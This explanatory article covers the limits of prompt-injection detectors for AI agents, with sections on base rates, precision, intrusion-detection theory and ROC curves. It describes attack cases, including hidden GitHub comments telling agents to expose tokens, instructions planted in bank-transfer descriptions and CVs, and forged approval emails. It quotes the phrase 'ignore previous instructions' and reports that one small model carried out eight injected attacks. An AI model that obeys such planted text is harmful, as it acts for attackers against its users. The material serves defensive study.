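# Limits on detecting malicious instructions when legitimate workflows look like attacks

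## Injected instructions and the ordinary requests they resemble

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, running commands or making payments. To do its work, an agent reads text that other people wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content the agent will read, to make it act for the attacker. One common defence is a detector, which is any rule, classifier or model that labels content or a proposed action as an attack or as benign. Detectors have trouble with these attacks partly because much legitimate work also arrives as instructions in emails and documents, sometimes in the same words an attacker would use.

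### How outside text reaches an agent

NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent systems as capable of planning and of "taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems", so an injection can do more harm. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said in a conference talk that a successful injection once produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

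Injected instructions can also arrive outside the inbox. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In their scenario, an attacker with no malware and no access to the victim's phone sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the assistant for a list of recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, and the model reads the attacker's text along with them.

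A language model takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the replies from tools as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes which token is likely to come next. In their *AlignSentinel* experiments, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a typical arrangement in which the software inserts each tool reply as an additional user message, with a marker at either end.

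Such markers help, but they are tokens too, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Research summarised by the developer Simon Willison suggests that models identify who is speaking partly by style. When the researchers reworded text to make it less typical of a given role label, their average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have noticed almost no change.

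Engineers have fixed this fault in other systems before. Telephone networks used to carry control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command.

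Current language models have no fix for prompt injection comparable to the one for SQL injection, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a system can do if an injection succeeds.

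The same post gives an example of the indirect form. A recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate never uses the system and only writes a document that it will process. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the prompt.

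A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, for instance by persuading it to explain how to make a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people were using "prompt injection" for this as well. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces Willison's definitions, in which a prompt injection always involves joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt. A jailbreak requires only a user and a model, whereas an indirect injection also requires an outsider and often harms the user.

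The terminology is still inconsistent, which matters to anyone comparing products. Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack direct if it aims to make an agent act, and indirect if it aims to make an email scanner pass a malicious message. A vendor's detection rate for "indirect prompt injection" may therefore refer to a different attack from the one described here.

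### Instructions that the user wants followed

An obvious way to detect injected instructions is to look for instructions in text that should contain only data. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to separate text that contains an injected instruction from text that does not. It reports an average false alarm rate of 0.5%. However, the method assumes that benign data typically contain no instructions to carry out, and its clean test data come from sources such as reading passages and exam questions. The reported rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector would raise false alarms in an office inbox, where legitimate emails often contain requests.

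Agents routinely receive benign instructions from outside sources. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool, which replies with advice such as "simplify complex sentences". The assistant calls the tool to get instructions like this and act on them. Setup guides list commands to run, invoices specify an amount to pay, an account and a due date, and a colleague's email may be just a list of tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that a defence cannot strip instructions out of an agent's context without breaking the workflows it is supposed to protect.

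A message that contains no instructions can still be unsafe. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports experiments by the security company Forcepoint in which forged content in an email thread altered an AI-generated summary. The attack used no hidden text or command-like wording, so a detector that looks for commands would miss it.

If instructions are neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, distinguishing malicious messages from legitimate ones depends largely on delegation and provenance.

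Delegation is what the user has authorised the agent to do, and within what limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a set of 4,200 pairs of emails that shows why delegation matters. In one pair, a contracts officer sends a draft supplier agreement. One version states that the reader's email assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails", while the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked it to do, not on either clause. It should send nothing if the user asked only for a summary of pending legal emails, but a user who asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts wants a reply.

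Users are often vague about what they have delegated to an agent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions and avoid broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." With a prompt that broad, it is hard to name a request that falls outside what the user delegated.

Email doesn't reliably show a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who wrote it. Whoever sends an email can type anything into the quoted messages at the bottom of the thread. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an automated attacker against an email assistant, the attacker's most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant then treated as the user's own instruction.

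### Requests for data and claims of approval

Two families of attack are especially hard to tell from ordinary work. The first is data extraction, in which the attacker asks for information to be sent somewhere it should not go. Suppose an accounts assistant receives this message from the finance director's mailbox: "Please send the March invoices to the auditor, Lena Hart, at the address below." The director may have written it because the company hired Hart last week, or a thief with the director's password may have written it and given their own address. The text and the mailbox are the same in both cases, which differ in who wrote the message and whether the company has an auditor called Hart.

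The second family is authorisation, in which the attacker claims that somebody has already agreed. An employee writes: "This refund has been approved by the head of department. Please pay it today." The message is benign if the head of department approved the refund by phone, and malicious if there was no call and the employee is lying. Knowing exactly who sent the message would not help, because the same person sends both versions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this point with a travel refund, where the problem is whether the approval happened. A defence that ignores every such claim will also ignore the true ones.

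Real attacks already resemble ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that outside researchers reported to the company. It opens as a friendly follow-up to last Thursday's meeting and lists plausible chores, such as finalising role descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. Further down, the writer claims that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and directs it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI says that for a filter, recognising such an email is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

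The best large example so far of the authorisation family targeted people. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails, sent between August 3 and 5, in which fraudsters posed as company executives and wrote to those companies' accounts payable departments. The supposed executive "approved" an invoice of nearly $50,000. The forged invoice and a forged conversation between the executive and the supplier's president appeared below the signature. A few of the giveaways Microsoft lists were in the wording, such as a misspelt subject line, which a more careful fraudster would correct. Others concerned provenance: display names that did not match the sending addresses, "forwarded" messages without the usual header data, and a lookalike domain registered only days earlier.

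By autumn, fraudsters were aiming similar messages at software. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign on October 22 that sent invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with fake reply chains. The emails also contained an instruction for AI email agents, hidden in white one-pixel text and invisible Unicode characters. This concealment probably makes the attack easier to detect, since few honest senders have a reason to hide text this way. Without it, a detector would have only an invoice and a claim that somebody had approved it to go on.

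Each of these attacks has look-alike requests, which are legitimate messages that ask for the same kind of act in the same kind of words. The genuine email about Lena Hart and the truthful refund request are examples. The number of look-alike requests an organisation receives greatly affects how useful its detector will be.

### The accounts assistant

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large company runs an accounts assistant that reads 1,000,000 messages a month and can send files and make payments. Of those messages, 10,000 are legitimate requests to send data or money (look-alike requests), and 10 are attacks worded like them. The other 989,990 are plain messages, such as newsletters, receipts and meeting notes, that nobody would mistake for an attack.

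Now suppose the company installs a crude detector that raises an alarm on every message requesting data or money. Every message falls into one of four groups. An alarm on an attack is a hit, and an attack that passes is a miss. An alarm on a benign message is a false alarm, and a benign message that passes is a correct pass.

| | Attacks | Benign messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 hits | 10,000 false alarms | 10,010 |
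| No alarm | 0 misses | 989,990 correct passes | 989,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

This table yields four rates. The hit rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 10 out of 10, or 100%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, here 10,000 out of 999,990, or about 1%. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are attacks, here 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, and it doesn't depend on which detector the company bought. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 10 out of 10,010, or about 0.1%.

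This detector cannot tell an attack from a look-alike request. It flags every look-alike, so its false alarm rate on those messages is 100%. Its overall false alarm rate is only 1% because that figure also counts 989,990 plain messages. A data sheet listing a 100% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate would make the detector look excellent, so a buyer also needs its false alarm rate on look-alikes as a separate number.

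A better detector than this one might notice a mismatched display name or a four-day-old domain, and so clear many of the 10,000 legitimate requests while still catching some of the 10 attacks. But if it receives only the text of a message and the name of the mailbox, the real and fake emails about Lena Hart are identical inputs, and it has no basis for labelling them differently. A stronger model would not change that, but a list of the company's current auditors might. Anyone choosing a detector, or designing the workflow around it, therefore needs to know how much of the error comes from the detector and how much from the limited information it receives.

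## Estimating how rare attacks are and what an alarm is worth

The accounts assistant's base rate of 10 attacks in 1,000,000 messages is invented. Few real base rates had been measured until 2026, when two research teams counted prompt injections on a large scale, one on GitHub and one on the open web. Their results show roughly how rare attacks are in public text, and a short formula converts a base rate into the chance that an alarm is real.

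### Attacks on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can report a problem in a public project (an "issue") or propose a change to it (a "pull request"). Many projects now run AI agents that sort, review or act on these. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Their data included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. The rest came from an archive that records only part of GitHub's activity.

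They looked for text inside HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives in full. For example, one issue in Google's gemini-cli project looks like an ordinary crash report. A hidden comment in it addresses the project's agent for finding duplicate issues and tells it to run a command that would expose an access token.

After a filter removed routine markers left by software, about 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. A fast language model screened these, and a stronger model re-examined what it flagged. The researchers then discarded text that came from project templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI. Only 43 of those were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

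Two thirds of the 2,281 texts came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, an agent that starts work on an issue posts a hidden claim, and the other agents leave that issue alone. Another 374 texts steered what an AI wrote, for instance by asking for a code review in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. If a detector flagged exactly these 2,281 texts, 98% of its alarms would be false.

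Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text written by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false. The false matches included ordinary English, such as "return exactly", and security reports that quoted an attack.

Language models did better at finding AI-directed text but were poor at recognising attacks. Of the 1,019 items that the stronger model labelled as attacks and that survived the template check, 32 were attacks, a precision of 3%. Another 101 were projects' own coordination messages, whose commanding tone resembles that of an attack. The model put the other 11 real attacks in a different category.

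The base rate rises at each step, because each step discards benign items:

| Items remaining | Number | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| With hidden text | 4,902,477 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 | 1 in 801 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 | 1 in 306 |
| Left after the template check | 5,251 | 1 in 122 |

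A detector placed late in such a sequence therefore works with a much higher base rate than one that reads everything, but it cannot catch attacks that earlier steps discarded. The table can include only attacks that survived every step, so the true number may be higher than 43.

### Injections on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion URLs from October 2025. They then checked the matches, grouping those with the same wording and position so they could judge many at once. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, spread over 9,676 pages on 285 hosts.

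That makes 43% of the matches genuine, compared with 6% for a similar phrase list on GitHub. The difference probably comes more from where the lists were used than from the lists themselves, since programmers on GitHub often quote injections to discuss or test them. A detector's precision in one place is therefore weak evidence of its precision in another.

The paper also gives a larger total of 15,387 injections, which includes results from searching for the same phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those searches returned only matching pages, so dividing the larger total by 1.2 billion doesn't give a proper rate. Nakibly and Babo do this to estimate the web's rate at roughly 13 injections per million pages. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 per million addresses.

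Few of these injections resemble the attacks that worry the owner of an accounts assistant. Many came from website owners trying to disrupt or deter software that copies their pages, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted the model's standing instructions. Even if all 13 came from Common Crawl, the rate would be about one per 92 million addresses.

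Google reported in April 2026 that its scans of Common Crawl had found a small number of attempts at data theft, mostly unsophisticated. Most matches from a simple search were harmless, often because the page was teaching readers about injection. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so a measured base rate may be out of date within months.

### What the counts leave out

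None of these researchers looked at private email. Common Crawl mostly lacks pages behind a login and would miss a site that shows an injection only to AI agents. The GitHub count excludes text that people can see, and the web count relies on known phrases. An email asking the assistant to send the March invoices to Lena Hart is visible and contains no suspicious phrase, so both methods would miss it. There is still no good public estimate of the base rate for attacks worded like ordinary requests.

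The counts are also of attempted attacks, not successful ones. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five recent models in a simulated setting, and four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, complied with eight of the attacks.

The average attack rate across GitHub is a poor guide to the risk to a particular project, because attackers choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by studying that project's setup.

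Four of the attacks hit gemini-cli. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. The rate for that project was therefore at least one attack in about 7,200 issues and pull requests, more than 450 times the average for GitHub. Picking out a project because it was attacked exaggerates the contrast, but attackers also single out departments that pay invoices. The fraudulent emails that Microsoft detected in August all went to accounts payable departments.

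The rate also depends on what counts as a separate attack. Eleven of the 43 GitHub attacks used the same bait, which one account posted in eleven of its own repositories on one day. Counting those as one incident lowers the total to 33 and the rate to one in 4.3 million.

For the accounts assistant, the choice of unit makes a larger difference. Suppose the assistant handles messages in sessions of 50, each attack falls in a different session, and the assistant proposes an action for every request to send data or money:

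| Unit examined | Cases a month | Attacks | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Session | 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Proposed action | 10,010 | 10 | 1 in 1,001 |

A base rate and a false alarm rate can be combined only if both refer to the same unit. Checking sessions instead of messages makes the base rate 50 times higher, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a benign session of 50 messages is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

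A company can try to measure its own base rate by investigating a random sample of messages, but the sample must be very large when attacks are rare. If *n* randomly chosen messages contain no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean messages.

Sampling only the requests for data or money is far more efficient. Among the assistant's 10,010 requests, a random 1,000 would contain one attack on average, although about 35% of those samples would contain none. With 3,000 requests, the chance of finding none falls to about 3%. Someone has to confirm each sampled request with the supposed sender, because rereading the text won't show whether it is genuine. The estimate covers only attacks made as requests.

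### Calculating precision

Suppose that a share *p* of all cases are attacks, and that a detector has a hit rate *h* and a false alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* cases, *N* × *p* are attacks, and the detector flags *N* × *p* × *h* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) cases are benign, and it flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* of those. Dividing the hits by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

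precision = (*h* × *p*) / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose the company gives its accounts assistant a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The detector catches 9 of the 10 attacks and also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 benign messages. Precision is 9 out of roughly 10,009, or 0.09%, so someone who investigates every alarm will find about one attack per 1,100 alarms.

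The same calculation in odds shows why an attack is still unlikely after an alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *h*/*f*, which here is 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm were 1 to 99,999, so the alarm raises them only to about 1 to 1,111.

The formula implies that when attacks are rare, half of the alarms are real if the false alarm rate is about equal to the hit rate times the base rate. For the accounts assistant, that is 0.9 × 0.00001, or one false alarm per 111,000 benign messages.

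GitHub would need a far lower false-alarm rate. A detector that caught all 43 attacks and raised one false alarm per 10,000 items would produce about 14,000 false alarms, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most one item in 3.3 million.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers met this problem before AI agents existed, when they built intrusion detection systems, software that monitors computers or networks for break-ins. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that these systems are limited mainly by how well they avoid false alarms, and less by how well they recognise intrusions.

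People often ignore base rates, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

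He then imagines a small installation with a few dozen computers and users, which produces 1,000,000 audit records a day (entries in a log of what users and programs do). He assumes one or two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. At two intrusions a day, 20 of the 1,000,000 records contain signs of an attack, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
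|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision only slightly, while a hundredfold increase in false alarms reduces it to almost zero. Axelsson concludes that a detector needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, a rate he suspects may be unattainable.

This conclusion depends on how much precision the users of a detector need. Axelsson assumes a single security officer who has other duties and would soon learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version published the following year, acknowledges that nobody had tested this in computer security and relies on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by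 the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few of the best came close to meeting it. He wrote that showing detectors could not meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they could. His result therefore sets a demanding target under stated assumptions but doesn't prove that detection must fail.

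One of those assumptions is the unit being counted. Axelsson groups the log into "events" of ten records each, which gives 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. Applied to single records, the same rate would mean ten. He admits that he "somewhat skirted the issue" and that different detectors and intrusions may call for different units.

### False alarms on look-alike requests

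Suppose the company replaces its detector with one that still catches 90% of attacks but has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. False alarms fall from 10,000 a month to about 1,000, and precision rises to 0.9%.

The average does not show which messages trigger those alarms, but nearly all of them probably fall on the 10,000 look-alike requests. In that case the detector wrongly flags 10% of those requests. The overall rate is a weighted average:

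overall rate = (share of look-alikes × rate on look-alikes) + (share of plain messages × rate on plain messages)

Look-alikes are about 1% of the benign messages, so a detector that flags 10% of them and no other benign messages has an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the company holds every flagged message, one in ten of the genuine requests that look like attacks will be late.

Another detector with the same overall rate but evenly spread errors would wrongly flag about 990 plain messages and only 10 look-alikes. Its precision would be identical, but its false alarms would be much quicker to deal with, because a person can dismiss a newsletter at a glance but may have to call someone about a payment.

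The false alarm rate that a vendor can advertise also depends on the mix of messages in the test. If half the benign messages were look-alikes, the detector that does worse on them would have a false alarm rate of 5%, while the other would stay at 0.1%. With no look-alikes in the test, the first detector's rate would be 0%. Even if the 0.5% rate that Zou and colleagues report for *PIShield* held in the accounts inbox, it would mean about 5,000 false alarms a month.

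For half the alarms to be real attacks, the assistant's detector could wrongly flag only 9 of the 10,000 look-alike requests (0.09%) and none of the other messages.

### When attackers set the base rate

Axelsson treats the base rate as a fixed property of the environment, like the frequency of a disease. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object that an intruder can change the base rate by attacking more or less often. An intruder can also lower the hit rate by evading the detector, and raise the false alarm rate by sending harmless material that triggers it.

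They therefore recommend judging a detector over a range of base rates. They plot the hit rate against precision for each base rate, so a buyer can see how far to trust an alarm if the base-rate estimate is wrong. The table below does something similar for the accounts assistant, with the hit rate fixed at 90%.

| Attacks a month | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.001% |
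|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |

A company that becomes a target may move down several rows in a week. At a false alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten alarms are still false even if attacks become a hundred times more common. Uncertainty about the base rate therefore casts much more doubt on Axelsson's exact figure than on his argument.

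Cárdenas and colleagues also propose testing against the worst attacker within plausible limits, but which attacker is worst depends on the measure. Precision is lowest when attacks are rarest, while the expected cost, which includes the damage from missed attacks, is in most practical cases highest when attacks are most frequent. A detector judged by precision will therefore look worst in a month with few attacks, when the company probably has least to lose.

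### Checking related alarms together

The figures so far are based on reviewing each alarm separately, but one check can sometimes settle many alarms. On GitHub, 7,890 of the 13,141 items that the stronger model kept were entirely template text, and the comparison with templates removed them all. On the web, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so reviewers could judge similar texts together.

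Suppose the accounts assistant's 10,000 false alarms are all genuine requests involving 500 regular recipients. If the company verifies each recipient's details once, and each of the 9 detected attacks names a different new recipient, it has 509 recipients to check instead of 10,009 messages. About 1.8% of the checks would uncover an attack, roughly 20 times the rate from checking every message, with no change to the detector.

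The gain depends on how the alarms are grouped. If the company grouped them by sender, a thief's message from the finance director's mailbox would appear among the director's genuine messages, and a reviewer might clear them all together. Repetition is also a poor guide to whether text is harmless. Nakibly and Babo chose not to discard text merely because it appeared many times, since a repeated instruction might be part of a real attack campaign.

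### When low precision is worth the cost

John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila responded to Axelsson in 2001 with a method that compares the cost of responding to a false alarm with the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) gives an extended account of it. Under this method, an alarm is worth acting on if the expected loss from ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of responding. If a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, responding is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in about 500 is real.

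The example uses data from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The simulated network had 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions in one day, a base rate of about 1 in 15,000. With the cost ratio at 500, the best setting for one of the detectors caught 72% of the intrusions and had a false alarm rate of 15 in 100,000. That gives about 31 hits and 99 false alarms. The best policy was to respond to every alarm, even though about three quarters of them were false.

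The method can justify much lower precision than that. For the same detector and cost ratio, Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that ignoring every alarm is best only if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion. GitHub's attack rate, one in 3.3 million items, is above that limit.

For the accounts assistant, the detector with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 1,111 false alarms for each hit, so checking every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about 1,111 times as much as a check. Suppose a successful attack costs $50,000, about the size of the invoices in Microsoft's case, and a check is a $10 phone call. Checking all 10,009 alarms costs about $100,000 and prevents up to $450,000 in losses. If fewer than about 22% of the detected attacks would have succeeded without a check, the calls cost more than they save. At $100 a check, checking every alarm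 would cost about $1 million, more than the losses it could prevent.

In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006) begin with a buyer choosing between a detector that catches 10% more attacks and one that raises 10% fewer false alarms. They distrust deciding by cost, because organisations usually have to guess the costs. Their alternative, taken from information theory, is the fraction by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an attack. It runs from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one, and takes the base rate of attacks into account.

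A fuller report, *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, applies this measure to a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same as the accounts assistant's. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of benign events scores 0.14. Cutting its misses to 1% raises the score to 0.18, while cutting its false alarms to 1% raises it to 0.31. This supports Axelsson's claim that reducing false alarms helps more than reducing misses when attacks are rare.

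However, a score of 0.31 is hard to use in practice. It belongs to a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, but the score doesn't show that fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms would be real. Cárdenas and colleagues make a similar complaint. They also show that, on the DARPA data, choosing the setting with the highest score is equivalent to assuming that a miss costs about 59 times as much as a false alarm. A buyer who uses the score to avoid estimating costs is therefore still relying on a cost ratio, but one that nobody in the company chose.

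Expected-cost calculations usually assume that someone will investigate the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which is the weakness that worried Axelsson. Cárdenas and colleagues suggest that when staff can't keep up, the company should assign a higher cost to each false alarm and make the detector less sensitive. If the backlog persists, switching the detector off eventually has the lowest expected cost, and the company then needs more people to check alarms or a better detector.

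## Choosing a detection threshold

The calculations so far treated each detector's hit rate and false alarm rate as fixed. But most detectors give each message a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, which the detector's owner chooses. Lowering the criterion catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so one detector can produce many different pairs of rates. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure how well the scores separate attacks from legitimate messages, independently of the criterion, and a rule for choosing the criterion.

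The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the mathematics to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers about ideal signal detectors. Spike Tanner applied their ideas to perception. Swets and David Green then developed a general theory of how people detect sensory stimuli, and their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic account. The theory dealt with a flaw in older perception experiments, which did not distinguish people who heard a faint tone better from people who were just readier to say they heard it.

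### Two distributions and a cut-off

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy imagines a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and sees a vague outline ahead. The walker combines these clues into a single impression of how likely it is that someone is there. The impression is usually stronger when someone is there, but it varies, so an empty street sometimes produces a stronger impression than an occupied one.

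A detector's scores behave in the same way. The scores of attacks form one distribution and the scores of benign messages form another, usually lower, and the two overlap. The standard version of the theory assumes that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

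d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A second formula gives the position of the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When c is 0, the criterion lies halfway between the two averages. The detector needs more evidence to raise an alarm when c is positive, and less when c is negative.

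*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from breast cancer screening. If doctors act whenever the estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they might detect 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act whenever it is above 2%, they might detect 95% and wrongly alarm 50%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.68 for the first policy and 1.64 for the second, while c falls from 0 to −0.82. Doctors detect more cancers under the second policy almost entirely because they act on less evidence.

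Definitions vary between publications, so it helps to check them before comparing figures. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate. Landy measures c from the average of the benign scores instead of the midpoint. An observer with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in another 60 therefore has a c of 0.39 under Landy's definition and −0.20 under the one used here, though d′ is 1.17 in both. Neither formula works if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each of the four outcomes, which turns 10 hits out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

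### ROC curves and what the area under them hides

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. A stricter criterion moves the detector down and to the left along its curve, while a higher d′ puts it on a curve closer to the top-left corner, where a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, reduces all this to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign message, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, since nobody has to choose a criterion first. But it averages over the whole curve, and a company with few attacks can use only the far left end. With equal-variance normal scores, the figures are as follows:

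| d′ | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |

Real curves can be much worse at low false alarm rates than their area suggests. Suppose 2% of look-alike requests score higher than every attack, and the other 98% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.98, the same as for a d′ of 3, but the detector catches no attacks at any false alarm rate below 2%. With 10,000 look-alikes, the company would have to accept 200 false alarms to catch any attacks.

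*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, warns that once the operator fixes a false alarm rate, the few clean cases with very high scores determine the threshold. The study's monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour.

Detectors for language models also have this problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, in 16 combinations of detector and model. In 11 of them, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more on at least one family of attacks but caught less than 20% of those attacks at a target false alarm rate of 5%. Among the earlier injection detectors compared in *PromptShield* (2025), the one with the highest AUROC did worse than another at low false alarm rates.

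Accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If nine out of ten test messages are attacks, a detector that flags everything is 90% accurate. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that assesses building damage, notes that a looser criterion can raise accuracy on a benchmark with many severe cases, even as the model gets worse at telling the cases apart.

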